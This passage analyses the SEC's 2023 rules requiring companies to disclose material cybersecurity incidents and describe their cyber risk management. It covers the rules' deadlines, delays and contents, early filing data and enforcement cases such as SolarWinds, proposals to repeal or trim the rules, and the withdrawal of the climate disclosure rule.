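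The rule sets no maximum time between discovering an incident and finding it material. In its adopting release, the SEC (2023) gave examples of unreasonable delay. A board committee may not put off its meeting beyond the time it normally takes to convene, and a company may not rewrite its procedures during an attack to give itself longer. Nor may a company wait for complete information if it already knows enough to find the incident material, for instance that hackers have taken large quantities of especially important data.

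However, the SEC said that following normal internal practices would be enough to show good faith. A company whose assessments usually take a month would therefore have a reasonable defence for taking a month. The rule is much stricter about delay after managers conclude that an incident is material than about delay in reaching that conclusion.

### What the report must contain

The company must describe the material aspects of the incident's nature, scope and timing. It must also describe the incident's material impact, or "reasonably likely" material impact, on the company. The SEC also uses "reasonably likely" for future effects in MD&A.

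The retailer might report that it discovered intruders on March 4, that they copied the records of 3 million customers, and that it closed its online store for six days. It might add that it expects lawsuits and has not yet determined the effect on its results. If the company does not yet have some of the required information, it must say so in the first report and supply the rest later in an amendment.

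The duty to amend covers only those gaps, so the retailer would not have to file again each time its investigators learned something new. But the SEC reminded companies that they may have to correct a statement that was untrue when they made it, or update one that has become materially inaccurate while investors still rely on it.

A company may leave out technical details about its systems, their weaknesses and its planned response if disclosing them would make the attack harder to deal with. The retailer would not have to identify the faulty server or explain how it planned to remove the intruders, but it could not withhold the incident itself just because the attack was ongoing.

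### Harm that is hard to price

Some commenters wanted a numerical trigger, such as a percentage of revenue. The SEC refused because an incident can be material without crossing any financial threshold. It kept the Supreme Court's definition of materiality instead of writing one for cybersecurity.

As under the 2018 guidance, companies have to consider damage to their reputation and customer relations, and possible lawsuits or government investigations. An incident may be material before it has caused any loss. If hackers steal a manufacturer's designs, the company may lose no sales this year, but it can foresee losing them once the thieves sell the designs.

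These effects count because of what they do to the company. If hackers steal medical records from a clinic chain, the direct costs may be small, but the chain may lose patients and face lawsuits. Harm to the patients matters under Item 1.05 to the extent that it affects the chain in ways that matter to investors. The item therefore still uses financial materiality, but it includes financial effects that nobody can yet quantify.

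### Related attacks and outside systems

The rule defines a cybersecurity incident as an unauthorized occurrence, "or a series of related unauthorized occurrences", that jeopardizes the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a company's information systems or the information in them. Suppose a company earns $50 million a year and suffers five intrusions that cost $800,000 each. Each costs 1.6% of profit, but together they cost $4 million, or 8%. If the intrusions are related, the company must judge their materiality by the total.

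The SEC gave two examples of related attacks: one attacker making many small, similar attacks close together in time, and several attackers exploiting the same weakness. It did not define "related", so it is unclear whether a company should combine, say, two thefts a year apart that both began with a stolen password.

The definition also covers accidents, such as a company exposing customer data by mistake, and incidents on systems that the company uses but does not own. Many commenters asked for an exemption for outside systems, because a company may know little about a failure at its cloud provider. The SEC replied that investors would care about a serious loss of data wherever the company stored it, and that an exemption would let companies avoid the rule by outsourcing their computing. A company generally has to report only what it learns through its normal contacts with the provider.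 The same failure might be material to a small customer that depends on the provider, but not to the provider itself.

### The Attorney General's delay

A company can postpone its report if the US Attorney General determines that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety and notifies the SEC in writing. The risk must come from the disclosure itself. According to the Department of Justice's guidelines (2023), cyberattacks often threaten the public, but disclosing them does so less often, and companies can usually describe an incident in general enough terms to avoid creating such a risk.

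The department expects companies to seek a delay mainly in three situations:

- The attackers used a weakness that has no well-known remedy, and disclosure could lead to more attacks.
- The affected system holds sensitive government information, and disclosure would expose it to further attack.
- The company is repairing critical infrastructure, and disclosure would undermine the repairs.

Government agencies can also ask for a delay, with the company's agreement, for example to protect a confidential source or a planned operation against the hackers. The Attorney General may let a company withhold only part of the information, such as the nature of the attack but not its timing.

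The first delay can last up to 30 days from the original deadline, and an extension can add up to 30 more. In extraordinary circumstances, a final extension can add up to 60 days, but only for national security. The retailer's deadline of March 20 could move to April 19, then to May 19 and finally to July 18. The SEC would have to grant any delay beyond that. If the Attorney General gives notice during a delay that the danger has passed, the company has four business days from that notice to file, according to Mondaq.

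The Attorney General has to act within the original four business days, so the Department of Justice asks companies to contact the FBI as early as possible, even well before they decide whether an incident is material. The National Law Review reported that the FBI won't process a request to delay disclosure unless it arrives immediately after the company determines that it must disclose. SEC staff said in December 2023 that consulting the Justice Department does not by itself make an incident material (Gerding). Some companies might have worried that calling the FBI would amount to admitting that it was.

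### Protection for late reports

Because managers have to judge materiality quickly, the SEC limited the consequences of filing late. A company that misses the deadline does not lose the right to use Form S-3, a short registration form that lets established companies raise money quickly. Failing to file a report that only Item 1.05 requires does not count as fraud under Rule 10b-5. The 2024 *Macquarie* decision on silence made this second protection less important.

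Neither protection covers a misleading report, and the SEC can still act against a company that files late. The SEC also rejected requests to let companies "furnish" the report instead of "filing" it, which would have reduced their liability for errors.

### What changed from the proposal

The SEC received more than 150 comment letters. Many commenters feared that the proposal would give attackers useful information or make companies decide too soon whether an incident was material. The table lists the main changes and the SEC's reasons for them.

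| Subject | 2022 proposal | 2023 rule | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of the report | Included whether the attack was continuing, whether hackers took data, and progress on repairs | Material aspects of the incident and its impact | Details could help attackers |
| Time to judge materiality | "As soon as reasonably practicable" | "Without unreasonable delay" | Companies might decide with too little information |
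| Delay for security reasons | None | With the Attorney General's approval | Disclosure can occasionally endanger the public |
| Later information | Material changes, in the next quarterly or annual report | Missing facts only, in an amended Form 8-K | Companies were unsure where to put updates, and investors can find an amendment sooner |
| Small incidents | Combine any that together become material | Combine related ones | Tracking every minor incident could require extensive new controls |
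| Managing cyber risk | Detailed list covering prevention, recovery plans and lessons from past incidents | General description of processes | Details could help attackers, and a list might influence how companies defend themselves |
| Directors' cyber expertise | Disclose | Dropped | Managers do most of this work, and the information may not be material at every company |

The SEC kept the four-day deadline, although commenters had suggested allowing up to 30 days or waiting until the company had contained the attack. It saw no reason to treat cyberattacks differently from other events that companies report on Form 8-K, some of which also come without warning, such as the resignation of a chief executive.

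### The annual description

Item 106 requires a company to describe its processes, if any, for assessing, identifying and managing material cyber risks, in enough detail for a reasonable investor to understand them. The company must say whether these processes are part of its wider risk management, whether it uses outside consultants or auditors, and whether it checks the risks its suppliers create. It must also disclose whether cyber risks, including those from past incidents, have materially affected it or are reasonably likely to.

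The company must then describe management's role in handling material cyber risks, including which managers are responsible and what relevant expertise they have. It must also describe the board's oversight of cyber risks, a requirement with no materiality qualifier. The SEC also omitted the qualifier from the board oversight requirement in its 2024 climate rule.

Some commenters wanted companies with no cybersecurity policies to say so. The SEC did not require this, reasoning that if a company reports a material cyber risk but describes no process for managing it, investors can infer that it has none. In 1998, companies without a Year 2000 contingency plan had to say so. That approach was clearer for investors, but admitting to having no cybersecurity policies would be more dangerous than admitting to having no Year 2000 plan, because it could help hackers choose targets.

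Companies had to include the description in annual reports for financial years ending on or after December 15, 2023. Item 1.05 applied from December 18, 2023, and from June 15, 2024, for smaller reporting companies.

### The majority's case

Gary Gensler, then SEC chair, compared losing millions of files in a cyberattack to losing a factory in a fire, since either may be material to investors (Cooley PubCo (2023)). Another commissioner in the majority, Lizarraga (2023), linked the rule to a bipartisan cybersecurity disclosure bill first introduced in Congress in 2015.

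The majority argued that the earlier guidance had improved disclosure but left it late and inconsistent. The SEC cited figures for 2021 showing that companies took 42 days on average to discover a breach and another 80 to disclose it. Investors therefore often waited months for news that employees, suppliers and the hackers could already have traded on. In 2022, only 35 of 71,505 Form 8-K filings reported material cyber incidents. Nobody knows how many material incidents there were, so the filings don't show how many incidents companies hid.

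The SEC also cited a study in which companies' shares fell by an average of 0.84% relative to similar shares in the three days after news of a cyberattack, an average loss of $495 million per attack. One commenter objected that many shares move by 1% on an ordinary day. The SEC answered that the study had already adjusted for general market movements. The study shows that attacks lower share prices on average, but not that most attacks are material. Its figures also imply an average company value of very roughly $59 billion, so the dollar average is a poor guide to losses at smaller companies.

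The SEC majority expected a mandatory rule to make silence more informative. Under the guidance, an investor could not tell whether a company that reported nothing had avoided attacks or was hiding one. The SEC thought silence under the new rule would generally mean that the company had not known of a material incident for more than four business days. This slightly overstates what silence would show, because a company may know about an attack for longer than that while it decides whether the attack is material.

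### Would early notice help attackers?

Peirce (2023), in *Harming Investors and Helping Hackers*, argued that existing rules were enough and that the new ones would help criminals. Attackers could learn from a Form 8-K that the company had found them, how much it knew and how much damage they had done, which would help them decide how much ransom to demand. Amendments would keep them up to date, and other hackers would learn that the company was vulnerable.

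The SEC accepted that some risk remained but thought investors' need for timely information justified it. It cited research that found no significant link between more specific cyber risk disclosures and later attacks. But that research covered general descriptions of risk, not reports of attacks in progress, and the SEC acknowledged that the findings might not apply to the new rule.

The SEC's main safeguard was to focus the report on the attack's impact instead of its technical details. This should make the report less useful to hackers, but it does little about ransom demands, because the impact is what an extortionist most wants to know. The danger of disclosure also depends on the type of attack. A report could alert a spy who is secretly copying documents, but hackers who have locked a company's files and demanded money already know that it has noticed them.

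### Would early notice mislead investors?

Peirce also feared that investors would overreact to vague early reports and that companies would report immaterial incidents to avoid criticism from the SEC later. The SEC replied that companies report only after finding an incident material and that waiting longer would cause far more mispricing.

In a simple example, an attack will eventually cost a company $30 million, but investors don't know about it, so the market overvalues the company by that amount. If a vague report leads investors to expect a $50 million loss, the market undervalues the company by $20 million, which is a smaller error. If they expect $110 million, the market undervalues it by $80 million, which is a larger error than if the company had said nothing. Early notice therefore makes the price more accurate as long as investors expect less than twice the true cost. The SEC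 had no data on how often investors would overestimate by more than that, but a company can reduce the risk by explaining what it knows and what it is still trying to find out.

### Special treatment for one risk

Uyeda (2023), in *Statement on the Final Rule*, objected that companies would have to disclose more about this one risk than about more important parts of their business, an objection he later repeated against the climate rule. He also thought it odd to require forecasts of an attack's effects within days, when a company reporting a major acquisition on Form 8-K does not have to forecast its effects. The comparison is fair, but companies usually want to promote their acquisitions and have good reason to keep quiet about attacks. Amir and colleagues' finding that managers tended to withhold the more severe attacks supports treating the two differently.

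The dissenters also criticized the SEC's treatment of costs. One commenter had estimated that the proposal would cost companies between $184.8 million and $308.1 million a year, after higher initial costs. The SEC called this a significant overestimate, partly because the commenter assumed that nearly every company would bear the full cost, when few would have a material incident in any given year. The SEC's objection is reasonable, but it could not quantify the total costs or the total benefits, so it relied on judgment in concluding that the rule was worthwhile.

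Uyeda also argued that most investors own shares in many companies, so they might prefer that companies delay news that could cause panic across the market, especially if an attack involved widely used software. The Attorney General's delay partly addresses this concern because it can apply when an attack exploits a weakness with no known remedy. Bank regulators can also ask for a delay, but only if the threat to the financial system amounts to a substantial risk to national security or public safety, so a fall in share prices would not be enough.

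## Cyber incident reports in practice, December 2023 to 2026

Companies have filed few reports under Item 1.05 since it took effect in December 2023. *Lessons Learned* (2025), the law firm Debevoise's review of the first year, counted 26 companies that had reported an incident under it by the end of 2024. *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents* (Block, 2025) found 54 filings by 36 companies up to November 12, 2025, and the data vendor edgar.tools counted 71 filings by June 2026.

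Filing counts are higher than company counts partly because many companies file more than once about the same attack. At Block's ratio of 1.5 filings per company, 71 filings would come from about 47 companies. ComplianceHub (2026) reports a later Debevoise count of only 29 companies by May 2026. That looks too low, because it implies just three new companies in nearly 17 months, while edgar.tools describes two or three incidents a month. Even 47 companies would be less than 1% of those that file on the SEC's domestic forms.

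The rule does not seem to have produced a surge of reports. Companies had already filed 35 in 2022, when reporting was voluntary. Reports under Item 8.01, a voluntary heading for "other events", did increase. Debevoise counted 34 companies that used it for cyber incidents in 2024.

### What the reports contained

The table gives Debevoise's figures for the 26 companies, including what they added in later amendments.

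| What the company reported | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data, or theft of it | 20 | 77% |
| Disruption to operations | 17 | 65% |
| New information in an amended Form 8-K | 13 | 50% |
| A material impact | 9 | 35% |
| The suspected attacker, by name or type | 6 | 23% |
| Payment of a ransom | 0 | 0% |

Companies reported disruption more readily than financial harm, probably because they notice at once when a factory stops. At 14 companies, the disruption came at least partly from their own efforts to contain the attack, such as shutting down systems.

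Of the nine companies that named a material impact, seven did so in their first report and two in an amendment. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025), from another law firm, states that no amendment had ever confirmed a material impact. Debevoise is more convincing because it describes the successive filings of a company whose amendment confirmed one.

The median company filed 4.5 business days after detecting the incident. The average was 7.88 days, because a few companies took much longer. Nearly half filed within four business days of detection, although the deadline runs only from the day managers find the incident material. In the figures the SEC cited for the rule, the average for 2021 was 80 days, but the two samples are not comparable because the newer one leaves out companies that are still deciding whether to report or have wrongly decided not to.

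Outsiders usually can't check whether a company met the deadline, because few companies disclose when they decided the incident was material. Edgar.tools found that date in only 12 of the 71 filings, and three of those 12 were late. That is not a good record, although the vendor describes compliance as strong. A company that knows it is late also has a reason to leave the date out. Outsiders can't check the timing of amendments either, because companies don't say when they obtained the missing information, according to Greenberg Traurig.

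### Why companies reported incidents they had not found material

Of the 17 companies that used Item 1.05 before late May 2024, only two disclosed a material impact in their first report. Many of the others said that the incident had not materially affected their finances, or that they did not yet know whether it had. Debevoise (2024) noticed after the first 11 companies had reported that they were disclosing incidents before they could analyse the financial effects, which the SEC had expected most companies to consider when judging materiality.

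Greenberg Traurig suggests that companies were afraid of being second-guessed. A simple calculation with invented figures shows how strong that incentive can be. Suppose an unnecessary report costs a company $500,000 in bad publicity, and failing to make a necessary one costs $5 million in penalties and lawsuits. If *p* is the chance that the incident will later look material, the company does better to report whenever

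$5 million × *p* > $500,000 × (1 − *p*)

which is true for any chance above about 9%. Managers who think an incident is probably immaterial may therefore still report it.

Some of these companies may also have used the right item but explained their choice badly. An incident can be material because of lost trust or likely lawsuits, but most of the companies' disclaimers covered only "financial condition or results of operations". Investors could not tell from such a disclaimer whether the company had found another material harm or was only being cautious.

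### The staff's statement of May 2024

On May 21, 2024, Erik Gerding of the SEC asked companies to use Item 1.05 only for incidents they had found material. They could still report other incidents voluntarily, preferably under Item 8.01. Jenner & Block quotes his concern that investors would mistake immaterial incidents for material ones, and the reverse, if companies reported every incident under the same item. He did not want to discourage voluntary reports, according to Loeb & Loeb's *SEC Director of Corporate Finance Issues Guidance on Disclosure of Cybersecurity Incidents*.

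A company that starts with Item 8.01 and later finds the incident material must file under Item 1.05 within the usual deadline. Gerding also said that if an attack is so serious that managers know it is material before they can work out its effects, the company should report it under Item 1.05 and add the effects in an amendment.

Companies changed their behavior quickly. The table uses Debevoise's figures up to the end of 2024.

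| | Before the statement | After the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Companies reporting under Item 1.05 | 17 | 9 |
| Companies reporting under Item 8.01 | 6 | 28 |
| First reports under Item 1.05 that named a material impact | 2 of 17 | 5 of 9 |

Item 1.05 accounted for about three-quarters of the reports before the statement and a quarter afterwards. Item 1.05 reports also became a better signal of materiality, since more than half of those filed after the statement named a material impact.

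Investors learned less about incidents that companies reported under Item 8.01 instead of Item 1.05. Item 8.01 has no deadline and no list of required contents, and Greenberg Traurig found that reports under it were considerably shorter. Investors may also never learn whether an incident was material. According to ComplianceHub, 50 companies had used Item 8.01 for cyber incidents by May 2026, and only five of them had also filed under Item 1.05. Most of the other 45 may have had minor incidents, but a company that has described materiality as "not yet determined" has little reason to return to the subject. It must still judge materiality without unreasonable delay, but outsiders will rarely know if it fails to do so.

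Between May 24 and July 26, 2024, SEC staff sent 14 letters to companies that had used Item 1.05. The staff asked why a company had chosen that item if it had not found the incident material, and requested more information about non-financial effects.

### Ransoms and private warnings

In June 2024 the staff published answers to questions about ransomware, in which attackers lock a company's files or threaten to publish them unless it pays. A company that pays and gets its systems back must still decide whether the incident was material. If it was, the company must report it, even if the attack ended before the report was due. An insurer's repayment of the ransom does not necessarily make the incident immaterial, and the size of the ransom does not by itself determine materiality. Companies must assess the materiality of related ransomware attacks together, as they do for other related incidents.

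The answers follow from the ordinary definition of materiality. A company might pay $1 million to end an attack that had already closed its warehouses for two weeks and exposed its customers' records. Investors would care much more about the closure and the exposed records than about the payment. The answers do not require a company to announce that it has paid, and none of the 26 companies in Debevoise's review announced a payment.

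Some companies worried that Item 1.05 stopped them from telling customers or suppliers more than they had told investors. In a statement on June 20, Gerding said it did not. A supplier can therefore give its customers the technical details they need to protect themselves. But the SEC's rules against selective disclosure still apply, so a company can't privately give material news to selected shareholders.

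### How judgements changed between filings

V.F. Corporation, which owns Vans and The North Face, filed one of the first reports on December 15, 2023, three days before the rule took effect. It told investors that it did not yet know the full scope of the attack or whether the attack was reasonably likely to have a material impact on its finances. On January 5 the SEC staff asked it to explain which operations the attack had affected and to describe all material impacts, including any on its reputation or relations with vendors. On January 18 the company amended its report with more about the scope and nature of the incident but added no material impacts.

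Debevoise describes a clearer change at an unnamed company. The company first reported the incident under Item 8.01, saying it had not determined whether the incident was reasonably likely to be material to its finances. It then filed under Item 1.05 because it had concluded that a material impact on its results was reasonably likely. In an amendment, it confirmed that the incident had materially affected its business and results. The staff intended the two items to work together this way, and investors learned something new from each filing.

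Another company also moved from Item 8.01 to Item 1.05, but reported that the incident had no material financial impact and was not reasonably likely to have one. It also listed remaining risks, including lawsuits, regulatory scrutiny and changes in customer behavior. One of these may have been why it used Item 1.05, but investors had to guess which.

AT&T's case raised a difficult question about when Item 1.05 applies. Hackers had stolen records of calls and text messages for nearly all of its customers. The company learned of the theft in April 2024 and reported it on July 12, after the Justice Department had twice approved a delay. It reported the theft under Item 1.05 but said it had not yet determined whether the incident was reasonably likely to have a material impact on its finances. On July 26, SEC staff asked why it had chosen that item.

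AT&T argued that an incident can be material even if the company has no material impacts to disclose. SEC staff rejected this in an unusually long letter on August 19. In their view, a company that calls an incident material must be able to identify a material impact, financial or otherwise, that has occurred or is reasonably likely to occur.

The Supreme Court's definition gives AT&T some support, because a reasonable investor could well consider the loss of nearly every customer's call records important before anyone knows what it will cost. But the investor would care because customers might leave or regulators might act, and the staff wanted the company to describe those effects. The staff's reading is therefore better for investors, provided a company can meet it by naming a likely type of harm without estimating the amount, as Gerding's statement in May had allowed.

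Companies still reported in stages in 2026. The medical device maker Stryker disclosed an incident under Item 8.01 on March 11, before it had determined whether a material impact was likely. The next day it described the disruption to its operations under Item 7.01, which is also voluntary. River Financial reported an incident under Item 1.05 on June 25 and amended the report three times in five weeks, according to the data vendor's guide *Cybersecurity Incidents*. *List all cybersecurity incidents in a date range* records that Levi Strauss used Item 8.01 on August 7 to report an attack in which an outsider used deception to gain access to three employees' computers.

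### What happened to share prices

Block measured how each company's share price changed from the close on the trading day before a filing to the close five trading days after it. Across the 54 filings, prices fell by an average of 3.07%. The results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 9.36 percentage points, so the true average fall could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to about 5.6%. If the filings had no effect on average, an average fall at least this large would occur by chance only about 1% of the time.

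Small companies accounted for all of the average fall. Shares fell by 7.49% on average after the 24 filings by companies worth less than $2 billion, and rose by 0.43% on average after the 29 filings by larger companies. A difference in this direction is not surprising, because an attack that costs $20 million takes 4% of the value of a $500 million company but only 0.02% of a $100 billion company's. Block found no significant difference between technology companies and others, or between shares that usually move more than the market and those that move less.

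Edgar.tools found a similar pattern in a larger set of filings. Shares fell over the five trading days after 41 of 61 filings, with a median change of −2.4%. If rises and falls were equally likely and the filings were independent, 41 or more falls would occur less than 1% of the time.

These results are rougher than the statistics suggest. Block used raw price changes without subtracting the overall market's movement. US shares mostly rose during the period, so subtracting it would probably make the average fall slightly larger. Block also treated a company's second and third filings as reports of new incidents. Many were probably amendments, because 15 of Block's 36 companies filed more than once, a share not far below the half that Debevoise found had amended their reports. Investors may already have reacted to the first report, in which case including the amendments would make the average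 fall look too small.

Many early filers told investors that the incidents had not materially affected their finances, and the result for larger companies is consistent with that. It does not prove them right, because an average can hide a few large share-price falls and news of an attack sometimes comes out before the filing. A better test would compare reports that named a material impact with those that did not. If the staff's distinction between Items 1.05 and 8.01 is useful to investors, the first group should show larger falls.

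Neither Block nor edgar.tools examined whether insiders sold shares before the reports. Amir and colleagues found that insiders traded on attacks their companies were withholding, but that was before the rule. The median time to report, 4.5 business days, leaves insiders much less time to trade than the months that were once common. But insider trading is most likely at companies that delay or never report, and those companies are missing from both samples.

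### SolarWinds and its customers

The SEC's main enforcement cases concerned disclosures that companies made before Item 1.05 existed. Most of the cases arose from SUNBURST, a 2020 attack in which hackers hid malicious code in software updates from SolarWinds and used it to enter its customers' systems.

In October 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds and its chief information security officer, alleging that they had misled investors about the company's security before a cyberattack and then played down the attack's extent. The SEC also argued that the company's weak cybersecurity violated a law requiring adequate internal accounting controls. This new use of the law would have let the SEC police how companies protect their computers as well as what they tell investors.

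On July 18, 2024, District Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the SEC's case against SolarWinds. He held that accounting controls exist to keep financial information accurate, not to prevent hacking. He also rejected the claims about what the company told investors just after it discovered the attack, because those claims relied on hindsight. He allowed a fraud claim over a statement on the company's website, which the SEC alleged made its security practices sound much better than they were.

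The ruling offers some reassurance to a company that has to file within days of discovering an attack, because a court should judge its report by what it knew at the time. It does not protect a company that makes claims about its defences that its own staff know to be false.

In October 2024 the SEC settled with four technology companies affected by SUNBURST. Unisys agreed to pay $4 million, Avaya $1 million, Check Point $995,000 and Mimecast $990,000, without admitting or denying the findings. According to the SEC, Unisys described the risk of attacks as hypothetical although it knew of two intrusions in which hackers had taken gigabytes of data. Avaya told investors that the hackers had accessed a limited number of email messages, but it knew they had also accessed at least 145 files in its cloud storage. Check Point described the intrusion only in generic terms, and Mimecast did not disclose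 what kind of code the hackers had stolen or how many encrypted credentials they had accessed.

Commissioners Peirce and Uyeda dissented. According to Mondaq's *SEC Dismisses SolarWinds Lawsuit*, they accused the SEC of playing "Monday morning quarterback", questioned whether the missing details were material, and wanted the SEC to treat attacked companies as victims. They also argued that companies don't have to identify their attackers or prove they investigated thoroughly.

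Their objections are stronger for the Mimecast settlement than for the Unisys one. Unisys presented known intrusions as a hypothetical risk, much as Yahoo and Facebook had done. Mimecast had disclosed the theft of code, and the dispute was about how much more investors needed to know. A company that has to guess which technical details the SEC will later consider material has good reason to disclose too many, including some that could help other attackers.

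That December Flagstar Bancorp settled with the SEC for $3.5 million. After a 2021 attack, the bank had reported that it had no evidence of unauthorized access to customer information. The SEC found that, the day before that report, the bank had learned that hackers had taken customers' names, social security numbers and account details. The SEC also faulted the bank's procedures, which did not specify who should judge materiality or what they should consider. The finding on procedures is useful to companies under Item 1.05, which have to make the same judgement faster.

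In November 2025 the SEC, SolarWinds and the security officer agreed to end the remaining case, with no admission of wrongdoing. The SEC said it was exercising its discretion and that the decision did not necessarily reflect its view of any other case. By then the two commissioners who dissented in 2024 were in the commission's majority, so companies could reasonably expect fewer cases about missing detail.

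As of May 2026, the SEC had not brought a case for a late or inadequate report under Item 1.05, according to ComplianceHub. No court has therefore had to rule on how long a company may take to decide whether an incident is material.

### The petition to repeal Item 1.05

In May 2025 five financial trade groups, led by the American Bankers Association, petitioned the SEC to rescind Item 1.05 and the matching requirement for foreign companies. They argued that public reports undermine the confidential reports that banks and other critical businesses make to the government. Banks, for example, have to notify their regulators of serious incidents within 36 hours. The groups also argued that the Attorney General's power to delay a report was too narrow and complicated, and that the mixture of mandatory and voluntary reports had confused the market.

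They also argued that criminals could use the rule as a threat. One gang had already tried this in November 2023, before the rule was in force, when it complained to the SEC that its victim, the software company MeridianLink, had not reported the attack. Such a threat works best against a company that is breaking the rule, but it may also put pressure on one that is still honestly deciding whether an incident is material.

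Item 1.05 did cause confusion in early 2024, when most reports under it named no material impact. The staff's statement reduced that confusion without changing the rule, so it is now a weaker reason for repeal. The argument about confidential reports is stronger, especially for an attack still under way, but a confidential report does not inform investors. Without Item 1.05, companies would again follow guidance that sets no deadline, and managers could more easily withhold news of severe attacks.

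The SEC (2025) lists three comment letters on the petition. One is from the chief executive of International Bancshares, a bank holding company, and another is from the National Association of Manufacturers. The third is a joint letter from Consumer Reports, the Consumer Federation of America, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Secure Resilient Future Foundation. None is from an investor organization, although the rule exists to inform investors.

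### Proposals to trim the annual description

Item 106, which requires an annual description of cyber risk management, affects far more companies than Item 1.05. Haapamäki and Sihvonen collected 3,440 of these descriptions from annual reports filed in 2024 for *Mandatory cybersecurity disclosure*. By the end of that year, 26 companies had reported an incident.

In early 2026, during the SEC's wider review of Regulation S-K, Uyeda suggested simplifying what companies must disclose about their cybersecurity policies and governance. *SEC Soliciting Comments On Potential Deregulation Of Public Company Disclosures* (Wang, 2026) reports that he wanted to avoid "shaming or indirectly compelling companies to change practices". The concern is reasonable, because a company with no security officer may hire one mainly to have something to describe. But more than 99% of companies have never filed under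 Item 1.05, and for them the annual description is the main information the SEC requires about cyber defences.

The SEC's May 2026 proposal to lighten the rules for most public companies does not appear to change either requirement. *SEC Proposes Rules Simplifying Filer Status Determinations and Increasing Disclosure Accommodations*, by Perry, Walsh and Zepralka, lists the items that smaller companies could omit or shorten, and Item 106 is not among them. The smallest companies would get more time to file annual and quarterly reports but would still have four business days to file Form 8-K. If the SEC adopts the proposal, many companies will no longer have to list risk factors but will still have to describe how they manage cyber risk.

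In September 2026, lawyers expected the SEC to issue a separate proposal to trim Regulation S-K that might cover cybersecurity, according to the National Law Review's *A Preview of SEC Fall Rulemaking for Public Companies*. A&O Shearman's *The SEC’s Public Company Agenda* (2026) reports that the SEC proposed new executive pay rules in November while continuing its line-by-line review of the rest of the regulation.

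## Withdrawal of the climate rule and the dispute over financial materiality, 2024 to 2026

Republican state attorneys general and industry groups argued that the SEC had no power to adopt the climate rule, while environmental groups argued that the rule did too little for investors. In March 2024 a judicial panel combined the lawsuits over the rule in the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court. On April 4 the SEC suspended the rule until the court decided the case.

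Under new leadership, the SEC voted on March 27, 2025, to stop defending the rule. That July it asked the court to decide the case anyway, according to Dewey's analysis for Harvard's environmental law program, *SEC Proposes to Rescind Climate-Related Risk Disclosure Rule* (2026). A decision that the rule was unlawful would have removed it without a new rulemaking, and could have stopped a later commission from reviving it. The court declined, and on September 12 it put the case on hold until the SEC either reconsidered the rule or resumed defending it. No court has therefore decided whether the rule was lawful.

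On May 29, 2026, the SEC proposed to rescind the whole rule. The proposal received more than 19,000 comments, most of them copies of three form letters, according to Mondaq's *Rescinded, Required, Pending* (2026). On August 31, the SEC told the court it was still reviewing them, and it does not appear to have adopted a final rescission by late November. The rule remains suspended, and the 2010 guidance applies in the meantime.

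The SEC argues that it had no authority to adopt the rule and that the rule was bad policy regardless. A court could uphold the rescission on policy grounds alone, without deciding whether the SEC had that authority.

### What Congress let the SEC require

Schedule A of the Securities Act of 1933 lists 32 kinds of information for registration statements, such as the company's business, its capital structure and what it pays its directors. The SEC may also require "such other information" as is "necessary or appropriate in the public interest or for the protection of investors". The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 sets out 12 categories of information for companies that list on an exchange. The SEC may decide how much detail to require in each category, and may require information "of comparable character" instead if a category doesn't suit some class of companies.

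In 2024 the SEC relied on the broad wording about protecting investors in the Securities Act and the Exchange Act. It now reads the two Acts together. The disclosures Congress listed in them all concern a company's business or finances, so the SEC believes anything it adds must be comparable. Under this reading, an addition is "necessary" only if existing rules do not already produce the information, and "appropriate" only if it resembles what Congress listed. The SEC thinks much of the climate rule fails this test, including the items on emissions, scenario analysis and internal carbon prices. It points out that many companies may not track such figures for business purposes.

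Dewey replies that "such other information" is an open-ended grant of power. The wording of the statutes gives this some support, because Congress wrote "of comparable character" into the 1934 Act's provision on substitutes but not into the sentence of the 1933 Act that lets the SEC add information. The SEC answers that courts often interpret general words in light of the specific items around them. Dewey also cites a clause of the 1934 Act that lets the SEC require "further financial statements", but this is weaker support because the clause covers only financial statements.

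The SEC's own history is harder for it to explain. Dewey notes that it added or updated requirements on risk factors in the 1960s, environmental risks in the 1970s, MD&A in the 1980s and executives' stock compensation in the 1990s, and argues that none has a direct counterpart in Schedule A. The compensation example is weak because Schedule A already covers officers' pay, but MD&A and risk factors are better examples. The SEC could say that both concern a company's own business and finances, but so did most of the climate rule, which covered how climate change affected the company. Much of the rule would meet a loose reading of "comparable", and a reading strict enough to exclude it might also exclude MD&A.

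Both sides also cite the 1970s as precedent. After a 1969 environmental law that applied to all federal agencies, the SEC required companies to disclose the material effects of complying with environmental regulations. In 1975 it refused to go much further, saying that it generally could not require disclosure solely to promote social goals unrelated to the securities laws. The SEC now treats that statement as evidence against the climate rule. But the 2024 majority had argued that investors needed the information, not that the rule would promote social goals, and the 1975 statement does not rule out requiring disclosure for investors' benefit.

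The SEC also invokes the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of "vast economic and political significance". Congress has considered several climate disclosure bills and passed none. Dewey objects that the doctrine is a tool for courts and that agencies should not use it to predict what courts will do. This objection is not very persuasive, because an agency has to stay within its powers whether or not anyone sues. Dewey's more serious objection is that if the climate rule raises a major question, any disclosure rule on a risk to the whole economy could raise one too.

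Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, courts interpret statutes without deferring to the agency. The SEC's new reading therefore does not bind courts, and a future commission could return to the old one unless a court had rejected it.

### Does "material" mean "financial"?

Investors have many strategies and values, but the SEC argues that the common interest of reasonable investors is financial return. It concludes that materiality is "a concept inherently rooted in financial considerations".

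Dewey calls this narrower than the Supreme Court's definition in *TSC*, which does not mention finance, and points out that courts have found corporate governance, legal violations and reputational risks material. Dewey cites, among other cases, the Ninth Circuit's decision on the Google+ bug. That decision rested largely on possible harm to Google's business, so it is consistent with the SEC's phrase if "financial" includes indirect effects. The 2024 rule also counted only effects on the company.

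The two sides disagree about how direct and certain a financial effect must be. The SEC objects that many of the rule's disclosures were "only secondarily or remotely" about the "past or immediate effects" of climate change on a company. Limiting disclosure to past or immediate effects would exclude most uncertain risks. That would be hard to reconcile with the SEC's own test for known uncertainties in MD&A, or with the Supreme Court's treatment of a possible merger in *Basic*.

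The SEC also describes material information as what a reasonable investor would consider important "in buying or selling securities". This leaves out voting, which the Court's test in *TSC* also covers. The omission matters especially for environmental information. In 1975 the SEC found that investors who wanted it would use it more for voting than for choosing investments. Index funds today also use it more for voting.

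### Why materiality qualifiers did not save the rule

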